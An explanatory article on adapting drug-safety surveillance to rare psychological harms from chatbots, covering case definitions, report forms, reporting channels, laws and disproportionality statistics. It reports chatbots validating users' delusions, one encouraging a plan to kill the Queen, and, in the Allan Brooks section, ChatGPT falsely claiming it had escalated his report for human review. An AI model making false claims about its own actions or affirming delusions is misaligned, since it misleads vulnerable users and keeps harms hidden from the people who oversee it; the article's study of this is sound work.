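# Detecting rare psychological harms from deployed chatbots using drug-safety surveillance methods

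## Drug-safety surveillance and the problem of rare chatbot harms

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines after they go on sale. It is needed because some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in the trials done before a medicine is licensed. It relies largely on accounts sent in by patients, relatives and clinicians who suspect that a medicine hurt someone. Similar accounts now exist about chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. They describe people who developed delusions, became manic or suicidal, or grew dependent on a chatbot during heavy use. Nobody knows how often this happens or how often the chatbot contributed. Since 2025, some psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed using drug-safety methods to find out.

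### The alleged harms

The accounts that have drawn the most attention concern delusions, false beliefs held firmly against the evidence. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, list the themes that recur in published cases: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth about reality, a chatbot that is conscious or even godlike, and a romance in which the user believes the chatbot loves them back. Most of the cases begin with ordinary use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who opened ChatGPT to help with his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. They also describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat log shows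 the chatbot reassuring her that she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can cause psychotic symptoms on their own.

The term "chatbot-associated delusions" covers false fixed beliefs that arise or worsen during chatbot use, without implying that the chatbot caused them. The press calls such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis and fits the cases poorly. Besides delusions, psychosis normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking, which the published cases seldom include. The name also implies that the AI caused the illness, which nobody has established.

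The chatbot harm that looks most common differs between news reports, psychiatric records and academic papers. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 cases. Death by suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 entries with full severity coding. A Danish review of psychiatric notes, cited by Olisaeloka and colleagues, found 38 patients with a recorded harm from chatbot use, mostly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Academic work leans towards emotional dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 papers and placed 36 under dependence and only 7 under AI psychosis. None of these counts ranks the harms by true frequency, partly because journalists pick up deaths and psychiatrists see people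 ill enough to need psychiatric care.

A rate of harm that would be negligible for most products matters for chatbots because they have so many users. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million a week in 2025. If it caused delusions in one user in 100,000 each year, that would be 8,000 people, spread so thinly that few doctors would see more than one. OpenAI has published far larger estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning, but those estimates include distress from any cause.

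### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Drug trials involve far fewer people than will take the drug once it is on the market. Studies before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what medical AI monitoring could borrow from drug safety. Trials also tend to leave out the very young, the very old and people with several illnesses.

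A trial of 3,000 people that records no cases of a harm is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000, which among 800 million users would be 800,000 people. This upper limit comes from the statistical "rule of three". If each person independently has probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* participants is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or above is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

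The ceiling is only an upper limit. The true rate may be zero, but the trial has little power to distinguish zero from a very low rate. European product information classes a side effect as "very rare" when it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of recording no cases. Investigators would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of observing at least one case, and a single case would prove little.

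*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, says that when a study finds no adverse effects, reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how many people they followed for how long. Chatbot testing does badly on both. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that safety tests mostly score scripted dialogues of one or a few turns, whereas users who deteriorate seem to do so over days or weeks, sometimes without the chatbot sending a single overtly unsafe message. A developer who runs 3,000 clean test dialogues cannot apply the rule of three to delusions among users, because no person was at risk in any of those dialogues.

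### Thalidomide and the spontaneous report

The thalidomide disaster persuaded governments to keep monitoring drugs after approval. From the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide in more than 50 countries as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about malformed babies whose mothers had taken the drug. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that McBride put the usual rate of malformations at 1.5% and the rate among women who had taken thalidomide in pregnancy at up to 20%. A German doctor, Widukind Lenz, also raised the suspicion that thalidomide was responsible, at a paediatric meeting. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that 12,000 infants were affected, of whom 40% died. The United States avoided the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration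 (FDA), thought the safety data insufficient and withheld approval.

McBride's letter resembled what drug regulators now call a spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm sent in by a user, relative, clinician, lawyer or company. After thalidomide, governments built permanent systems to collect such accounts. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in the 1960s, and in 1968 ten countries began pooling reports through the World Health Organization. That network had 165 member countries by 2019, according to *WHODrug*, a history of the programme's drug dictionary. The FDA launched its current reporting channel, MedWatch, in 1993.

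In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, Alexandre Hudon, the psychiatrist who co-wrote the review of news articles, compares chatbots to thalidomide, where worrying reports also came before any formal epidemiology. But the harm from thalidomide was easier to see. The limb malformations it caused are otherwise very rare, so a cluster of them stood out, and McBride saw about thirteen times the usual rate. Psychosis and suicidal crises are common in people who have never used a chatbot, so a few dozen cases among hundreds of millions of users do not stand out from the background rate, which is how often the harm would occur in the same population without the exposure.

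### From a report to a decision

Suppose a woman tells a regulator that her brother became paranoid two weeks after he started a new medicine. A good report gives the drug, dose, dates and batch number, the other medicines he took, what happened next and who is reporting. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the current international guideline is that companies should take no more than 15 calendar days to pass on reports that qualify for fast handling. Most harms are never reported. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* cites an estimate that people in Britain report only 10% of serious drug reactions and 2–4% of non-serious ones. The number of reports divided by the number of true harms is called the report-to-incidence ratio, which on this estimate is about 0.1 for serious reactions.

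Staff then code the report by translating the sister's words into standard terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary, so that "he thought the neighbours were spying on him" and "persecutory ideas" are counted together. They also need a case definition, the written criteria for deciding whether a report counts as an instance of the harm.

Once analysts have enough coded reports, they look for a signal, which is information that suggests but does not prove a new link between a product and a harm, and that deserves investigation. The usual tool is disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given harm with the same share for other products. The most common measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR), the odds of the harm among one product's reports divided by the odds among the comparison reports. If a medicine has an ROR of 3 for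 paranoia, paranoia is over-represented among its reports, but this does not mean that patients who take it face three times the risk, because the calculation does not include the number of patients taking it.

In the assessment stage, reviewers return to the single case and make a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the product contributed to one person's harm. They ask whether the paranoia faded when the brother stopped the medicine (dechallenge) and whether it returned when he resumed (rechallenge). They also look for other explanations, including reverse causation, in which the illness or its early stage leads to the exposure. For example, the brother may have started the medicine because he was sleeping badly, and the bad sleep may have been the first sign of psychosis. Reviewers then classify the case as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, or put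 it in one of two further categories for cases that they cannot yet classify or cannot assess at all.

Confirming a suspected link requires a different kind of data. Epidemiologists compare people who took the medicine with similar people who did not, or compare the observed number of cases with the background rate. If the link holds up, the regulator changes the label, restricts who may take the drug or removes it from sale. The label will often state how common the harm is. Despite decades of experience with spontaneous reports, they still do not measure this frequency, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance explicitly advises companies against estimating it from reporting rates.

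### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher, extended the idea to software. The Regenstrief Institute used the word "algorithmovigilance" in the title of *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), a news item about a panel on which Embí, then the institute's president, spoke. He made the full case in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. A slide presentation by Embí (2024) defines the term as the scientific evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. He reasoned that an algorithm performs differently with new data, in new settings and with different people operating it, so a single approval guarantees little.

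Balendran and colleagues turned the analogy with drug safety into five principles. Hospitals and developers should keep evaluating an AI system after its approval. Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, should be able to file a case report. Reports should use a shared vocabulary for data and models. Someone should assess causality when things go wrong, and clinicians and patients should be told about known harms. The principles were written for medical AI, such as software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Engineers can investigate a wrong output from such software by rerunning the system under the same conditions, then testing its components separately to find the one responsible. This method doesn't suit a delusion, which develops over weeks in a person whose experience engineers cannot repeat.

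Calls to monitor chatbots in this way began in 2025. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) surveyed chatbot harms from news and academic sources and described its evidence as anecdotal, because no one had monitored the harms systematically. An FDA advisory committee that discussed AI devices for mental health listed post-market monitoring among the safeguards it wanted, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes "digital psychopathovigilance", with a classification of harms that makes no assumption about their cause. Au Yeung and colleagues go furthest towards a working system. They argue that clinicians see the patients but not the model, developers hold the conversation logs but lack clinical training, and regulators have powers but no signal to act on. They want a feedback loop connecting the three groups, and suggest adapting the Yellow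 Card scheme to take reports about AI.

Few existing laws require anyone to take part in such a surveillance loop. The law-firm blog Health Law Advisor observed in 2025 that generative AI products in the United States had generally not been subject to FDA review before sale or to FDA surveillance requirements afterwards. Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for medical devices in June 2025, but general-purpose chatbots are not usually sold as medical devices.

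### How the reports can mislead

Even a well-run reporting system would be distorted by stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, official warnings or lawsuits rather than by a rise in harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the OECD's AI incident monitor, which gathers news stories, for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. More people used chatbots in 2025, but there were also more lawsuits and more reporters on the subject, so the two totals can't show how much of the increase came from a rise in harm. If the press had covered one case in fifty in 2024 and one in five in 2025, the count would have risen tenfold with no change in harm.

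A self-selected sample consists of people who chose to come forward. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from such a sample, which often describe intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to validate the user's beliefs. These accounts help describe the reported harm, but they cannot show that intensive use raises the risk, because heavy users who came to no harm had no reason to answer the survey.

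Clinicians with confirmation bias look for, and give extra weight to, evidence for an explanation they already have in mind. Au Yeung and colleagues advise doctors to ask about chatbot use whenever they assess new psychosis, which is sensible for finding cases. But around half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). If patients resemble other adults in this, about 50 of every 100 people with new psychosis will answer yes, even if chatbots have never harmed anybody. A doctor who has read news stories about chatbot harms may treat each of those 50 answers as evidence that a chatbot contributed to the psychosis.

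The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The psychiatrist John Torous, in an article carried by Spill, said that emergency departments and clinics were seeing something "very different" from what the press described. His account is stronger evidence against a large wave of cases than against a rare harm, which a few clinics could easily miss, particularly if their staff do not ask about it.

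### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

Drug-safety methods are difficult to apply to chatbots partly because chatbot use has no agreed unit comparable to a drug's dose in milligrams. Counting hours or messages would wrongly rank ten hours of programming help above one hour of confiding in the chatbot late at night. Psychiatrists suspect that the purpose and timing of use matter, as does how much the user treats the chatbot as a person, but no one has shown which of these to measure.

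A drug also stays the same from month to month, and its batch number identifies it, but a company can change a chatbot's model or hidden instructions overnight without telling users. Reports naming the same chatbot in March and June may therefore concern products that behave quite differently, and the people who submit them will rarely know which version was involved.

Each chatbot user shapes the text they receive, whereas patients who take the same tablet all receive the same molecule, though their bodies may handle it differently. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points to evidence that bad outcomes depend heavily on the user's circumstances and build up over long conversations. It therefore proposes that monitors look for narrowly defined chatbot behaviours that could lead to harm, instead of trying to label single exchanges as harmful. Because users shape the text, reverse causation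 is also harder to exclude than it is with a drug. Someone in the early stage of a delusion may seek out long conversations about it and will then get replies about it, so the illness produces part of the exposure.

Pharmacy and insurance records often show who received a drug and from what date, which gives researchers a count of users and a comparison group. For chatbots, the only equivalent is the companies' own account data, which contain no medical diagnoses. The companies do have transcripts of the exposure itself, which drug regulators never had. Of the 61 news reports that Chung and colleagues coded, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. Drug-safety reviewers usually have a medical history to read but cannot observe what the drug did.

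## Defining the harm and collecting usable reports

Before analysts can count chatbot harms, they have to agree on what makes one case, because the total depends on the definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examines how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when an American user sought support. The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm linked to AI, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each 2024 entry concerned one person's suicide. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its user numbers. The 2025 total is therefore 6 if analysts count individuals with their own entry, 12 if they count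 entries, and between 10,014 and 110,025 if they use the researchers' estimate of all the harms those entries describe.

### Writing a case definition

A definition of chatbot-associated delusions has to separate a delusion from an odd opinion. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, adds to the usual definition the condition that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. This condition matters because Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. Counting everyone with that belief would produce tens of millions of cases in the United States. The definition therefore needs something more, such as a belief that the chatbot has chosen the user for a mission, or a loss of work, sleep or safety that followed from the belief.

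A working definition might be a fixed false belief, unusual in the person's community, that lasted at least a week, led to distress, danger or loss of function, and began or clearly worsened during use of a named chatbot or within 30 days of the last use. The week and the 30 days are arbitrary, but analysts should fix such numbers before they read the reports. Otherwise, they may choose numbers that fit the cases they expected to find. The definition links the delusion to the chatbot only by timing. If it required the chatbot to have caused the delusion, whoever filed the report would have to settle the question that the reports are meant to help investigate.

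Evidence will be stronger for some cases than for others. The Brighton Collaboration, which writes case definitions for harms after vaccination, handles this by grading each case on how certain the diagnosis is. Analysts can then check whether a pattern remains when they exclude the least certain cases. For chatbots, the top grade could require both a clinician's examination and a transcript, the middle grade either of the two, and the lowest grade only an account from the user or a relative. Most of the 34 news reports that Chung and colleagues found to rest mainly on chat logs or screenshots would get the middle grade.

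Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have lived through such episodes to agree on the actual criteria through a Delphi process, in which a panel votes over several rounds until its answers converge. They offer no criteria themselves because they doubt anyone yet knows whether published cases follow a consistent pattern. They also warn that people already use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychotic symptoms and for intense emotional dependence, and that it could become slang for a chatbot's ordinary errors. Mania, suicidal crises and dependence each need a separate definition.

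### A dictionary for chatbot harms

MedDRA, the drug-safety dictionary, arranges its terms in five levels, from everyday wording up to broad groups such as psychiatric disorders. One harm can be recorded under many terms, so MedDRA's maintainers also publish standard groupings. The grouping for suicide and self-injury includes completed suicide, suicide attempt and suicidal ideation, and it lets analysts at different agencies retrieve the same reports. Many groupings have a narrow version, with terms that very probably describe the harm, and a broad version that adds vaguer terms.

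Suppose 100 of 10,000 chatbot reports describe real delusions. A broad search that catches 95 of them, along with 5% of the other reports, returns 590 reports, of which 16% are correct matches. A narrow search that catches 60 of them and 0.2% of the others returns about 80 reports, of which 75% are correct. The broad search suits a first sweep in which staff read every report. The narrow search is safer for an automated comparison between products, because 495 false matches could easily hide a difference in the 95 true ones.

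MedDRA already has most of the harm terms that a chatbot dictionary would need, including terms for grandiose and persecutory delusions, mania and suicidal ideation. It has no terms for what the chatbot did, so coders would need new ones for agreement with a false belief, claims to be conscious, declarations of love, false claims about the product's abilities, instructions for self-harm and failure to point the user to help. They should record the chatbot's behavior separately from the harm, because a safety test can produce a dangerous reply that reaches no vulnerable person, and a user can become deluded after replies that look harmless.

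Existing lists could supply some of the terms. Diel and colleagues catalogued 22 types of harm in five categories, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026). But their review also covers hallucination, bias and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter the user). These are properties of the chatbot's output, so a coder would have to move them to the other half of the dictionary.

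### Four roles for the chatbot

Reports that meet the same case definition can imply different roles for the chatbot. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed sorting cases by whether the chatbot was a catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object. The abstract defines each role and is on the website of Torous's group, the Division of Digital Psychiatry in Boston. Torous explained the differences in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), partly by asking what would happen if someone took the chatbot away.

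A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it brings on symptoms in a person who was healthy before. In one of the article's examples, which seems to fit, a father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and a delusion about formulas that could alter reality. If the chatbot was a catalyst, he would not have fallen ill without it, or at least not then. Researchers would test such a claim by comparing how often previously healthy users and similar non-users develop a first psychosis.

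An amplifier worsens symptoms that the person already had. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night. Because the patient already has a diagnosis, a study that counted only new diagnoses would miss the effect. Researchers would have to look at relapses or hospital admissions among people already diagnosed.

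A chatbot acts as a coauthor when it helps a user develop a harmful story, sometimes up to the point where the user acts on it. In 2021 a man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a companion chatbot had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. The causal claim in this case is that the chatbot contributed to his actions, and he might have been just as ill without it. In such cases, the outcome to count is the dangerous act, and the best evidence is the chat transcript.

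A chatbot is the object of a delusion when the delusion is about the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot helped cause it. People have long had delusions that the radio or television was talking to them, and Torous points out that nobody reasonably blames the device. A person in the early stages of schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop schizophrenia even if relatives took the chatbot away.

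If 100 reports consisted of 10 catalyst, 50 amplifier, 10 coauthor and 30 object cases, removing the chatbot might have prevented 10 illnesses, eased 50 and averted 10 dangerous acts. The other 30 people would be about as ill without it. Reporting only the total of 100 cases of "AI psychosis" would omit these differences. Torous believes that catalyst cases are very rare and the others more common, though this is based on what clinicians see, not on a count.

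The "catalyst" and "amplifier" categories are hard to tell apart when someone has had symptoms but no diagnosis. In the interview, Torous reserves "catalyst" for people with no previous psychotic illness and "amplifier" for people with a documented history. Someone who has been suspicious of the neighbours for months but has told no doctor would be a catalyst case according to their records and an amplifier case according to their symptoms. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, rated only 3 of 28 patients as catalyst cases, although 17 were in their first psychotic episode. People who file reports should therefore not have to choose a role. They can supply dates and earlier diagnoses, which trained assessors can use to assign one or more roles.

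### Recording the exposure

A drug report can often describe the exposure in one line, such as 20 mg a day since 3 March. A chatbot report needs at least the product, model version, memory setting, hours of use per day, start date and total duration of use.

The version is the hardest of these for users to supply, but a company can look it up from the account and the dates. The memory setting determines whether the chatbot carries information from one conversation into the next. With memory on, a belief the user mentioned on Monday can come back unprompted in Tuesday's replies, so two people who each use the same model four hours a day may have quite different exposures if their memory settings differ.

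Reports need to record dates of use more carefully than they usually do. Suppose a man opened an account in January 2024 and used it for recipes. His sister first noticed paranoid remarks on 20 April 2025, and on 1 May he began talking to the chatbot for five hours a night. A report with only the date of first use would place his symptoms 15 months after exposure began, which looks compatible with harm from the chatbot. If the report also gives the date heavy use began, the symptoms precede it by 11 days, and reverse causation becomes the better explanation.

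Au Yeung and colleagues propose that doctors take a "technological history", which would supply much of this information. Doctors would ask which systems the patient uses, whether by text or voice, how often and how late at night, and what the conversations are like. They would also ask whether the patient has named the chatbot or fallen in love with it, whether its replies have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. Torous suspects that the main risks are conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice, since these often appear in public reports of harm. A report form should ask about these in the same words each time, so that researchers can later ask the same questions of heavy users who stay well.

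### A minimum report form

Drug regulators treat a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected harm. They deliberately require little so that people will send reports, and they can ask for missing details later. British regulators also want details such as medical history and the timing of the reaction when people can provide them, according to an article in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors.

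A chatbot form could keep the same four elements and add dates to two of them.

| Element | Minimum for a drug | Minimum for a chatbot | Useful extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Initials, age, sex or another sign of a real person | The same | Earlier diagnoses, sleep, medicines and recreational drugs |
| Reporter | Someone the regulator can identify | The same, and whether this is the user, a relative, a clinician, a lawyer, a journalist or the company | What prompted the report |
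| Product | Name of the medicine | Name of the chatbot, with dates of first and latest use | Model version, memory setting, text or voice, hours per day, date heavy use began |
| Event | At least one suspected reaction | What happened, in the reporter's words, with the date of the first sign | Outcome, effect of stopping and resuming, transcript |

The dates are compulsory because without them nobody can link the event to a version of the product or tell whether the symptoms began before the person used it. Most other details should stay optional. If 5% of the remaining people gave up at each compulsory question, 81% would finish a form with 4 such questions and 36% would finish one with 20.

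Initials and dates also help staff spot duplicates. A man's sister, his lawyer and a newspaper may all describe the same episode, and a database that counts these as three cases will exaggerate the harm, especially for widely publicised episodes. The question about what prompted the report, which standard drug forms lack, would help analysts recognise a wave of reports that followed a news story.

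A person with a delusion is unlikely to report it as a harm, so relatives need to be able to use the reporting form too. The form also has to be where people will find it. *Digital mental health technology*, a study of users, carers and health professionals by Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad for the British medicines regulator, explored whether people would recognise harm from mental health apps and whether reporting tools inside apps and app stores would help them report it.

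### Where reports go now

People who want to report a chatbot harm have several places to send it, none of which was built for the purpose.

| Channel | What it collects | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from the public, mostly news stories, with the developer, the deployer and the harmed party | Medical history, model version, dates of use |
| OECD incident monitor | News stories, with AI-generated summaries and labels | Submissions from the public, individual case records |
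| Support-group forms | First-hand accounts from users and relatives, sometimes with transcripts | Clinical confirmation, heavy users who came to no harm |
| Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumers' own descriptions of a problem with a named company | Medical questions, clinical follow-up, standard coding |
| Company feedback | Ratings and messages that the company can link to an account | Medical history, outside access |
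| UK Yellow Card scheme | Structured reports from anyone about medicines and medical devices | Chatbots with no medical purpose |
| FDA databases | Reports about drugs and devices from the public, clinicians and manufacturers | A product category for general chatbots |

Public incident databases use different definitions of an incident, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires that an AI system has caused harm or infringed someone's rights. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is "implicated", which is closer to drug-safety practice, where suspicion is enough. Agarwal and Nene also found that the database shared only six data fields with a similar collection called AIAAIC. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held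 657 incidents, and four named contributors had submitted about half of them, so its contents depend heavily on what a few volunteers happen to read.

The OECD monitor's records cannot serve as case reports, as one entry shows. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* lists the Danish review of 54,000 patients' psychiatric notes as a single incident. Its AI-generated explanation contains the claim that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening illness and suicides, which a review of patients' notes cannot establish.

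FTC complaints come directly from the people affected, and Gizmodo published some about ChatGPT and mental health in August 2025. But the agency's form is designed for consumer problems such as fraud, and if a complaint leaves out a detail such as a week of sleeplessness before the crisis, that detail is usually never added. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered several companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission. That inquiry may produce company data, but it does not create a register of cases.

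The Yellow Card scheme has the best form, but its scope is too narrow. The MHRA, the British medicines regulator that runs the scheme, says anyone can use it to report a problem with a medical device, which includes software and AI. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) includes therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions in its examples of serious incidents for manufacturers to report. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such duty, even if its chatbot sends the same reply to the same person. Yet MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and says that some of these chatbots may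 fall outside device regulation.

American device reporting has the same gap. As of November 2026, the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. A psychiatrist can describe a patient's chatbot use in a report about an antidepressant, but an analyst who searches by product will find that report only under the antidepressant's name.

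Au Yeung and colleagues' proposal to open the Yellow Card scheme to AI harms would fix the scope if the MHRA also added the exposure questions. It would still leave the medical details with the regulator and the model version with the company. To bring them together, the MHRA could ask the person reporting to consent to a lookup, send the company an account code and a date range, and get back the version, the memory setting and the hours of use.

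### Allan Brooks's report

A user who reports a harm to a chatbot company may not reach anyone who can act on it. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent almost a month talking with ChatGPT, which convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised he had been misled and tried to warn OpenAI.

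When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later he asked about progress, and it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

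Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a severe psychological impact and offering full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and wanted the matter escalated. The next message explained that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he mark bad answers with a thumbs-down. He sent more detail, with files of excerpts, and again got no sign that anyone had read it.

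Brooks's emails had everything a valid drug report needs: a patient who was also the reporter, a named product and a described harm. He also offered the transcript, which has no equivalent in a drug report. A pharmaceutical company that received a similar email about a tablet would have to log it and decide whether it was serious enough for the regulator's 15-day deadline. ChatGPT's false promises in the chat may damage surveillance more than OpenAI's poor email replies, because a user who believes a report is already under review has no reason to file another. Brooks was suspicious enough to check, but Adler mentions another distressed user, later killed in an encounter with police, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

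### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law will produce public statistics but no case reports. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and JCOTS notes concerns that these exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

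The annual report must state how many times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing harmful replies about them. The law forbids operators from including anything else, so the report does not cover delusions, mania, deaths or the number of users.

The number of referrals a company reports depends as much on its detector as on its users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If the chatbot referred each of them once a week, OpenAI would report about 62 million referrals a year. If its detector missed half of them, OpenAI would report 31 million, and its product would appear safer.

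An earlier draft of SB 243 would have been more informative. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, with independent audits of their compliance. The second count would at least have measured the chatbot's behavior. Legislators replaced both counts with the number of referrals.

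The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the drug model because it requires reports of individual incidents. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, including any death or serious harm to a person's health that the system directly or indirectly led to. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and does not normally include general chatbots. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

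Article 55 matters more for chatbots. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that this requirement therefore applies to the company that makes a leading model, but not to a separate firm that runs a companion app on top of it. It adds that no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports made under the two articles.

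These reports would also be hard to use for signal detection because Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report an incident only once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. Drug companies must report serious suspected reactions without first deciding that the drug was responsible. If chatbot companies apply the AI Act's test to delusions, they will leave out most of the uncertain cases, and nearly every case is uncertain when a harm is new.

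Newer American laws on frontier AI do not fill the gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of developers. They cover events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so one user's psychosis would not qualify.

State chatbot laws are more promising. Sixteen states passed one in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS, and several modelled theirs on SB 243. The laws commonly require annual reports on safety metrics and adverse incidents. How useful these reports are will depend on their format, because an analyst can calculate a reporting odds ratio only from individual records that each name a product and an event, and cannot recover those records from an annual total.

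JCOTS has suggested that Virginia go further. Companies would report adverse incidents to the state's health and behavioural health departments and file a yearly report on users' complaints, while local mental health services would collect data on crises linked to digital products. The state would then have a source of cases independent of companies, and clinicians at the local services could ask patients about earlier illness, sleep and drugs. The services would still need the companies to tell them which model a patient had been using.

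## Finding harms that are reported unusually often with one chatbot

Disproportionality analysis compares products by the share of their reports that concern a given harm. It uses a product's other reports as a stand-in for its number of users, which is unknown. According to Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Bruno Stricker published the first such analysis in 1992, on the antibiotic cefaclor and serum sickness, an immune reaction.

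### Three ways to measure an excess

The analyst sorts every report into one of four cells.

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| Comparison products | c | d |

In these terms, the reporting odds ratio is:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc

95% limits = exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The smallest cell contributes the most to the square root. Even with a very large comparison group, an observed ROR of 2 needs about 8 reports of the harm with that chatbot before its lower confidence limit rises above 1, and an observed ROR of 1.5 needs about 24.

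The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) uses shares of reports instead of odds:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)]

95% limits = exp[ln PRR ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))]

The PRR and the ROR are nearly equal when the harm is rare in the database, but they differ more when it makes up a large share of the reports, as delusions might in a chatbot database.

The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, O = a, with the number expected if product and harm were unrelated. With N reports in total, the expected number is E = (a + b)(a + c)/N, and

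IC = log₂[(O + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)]

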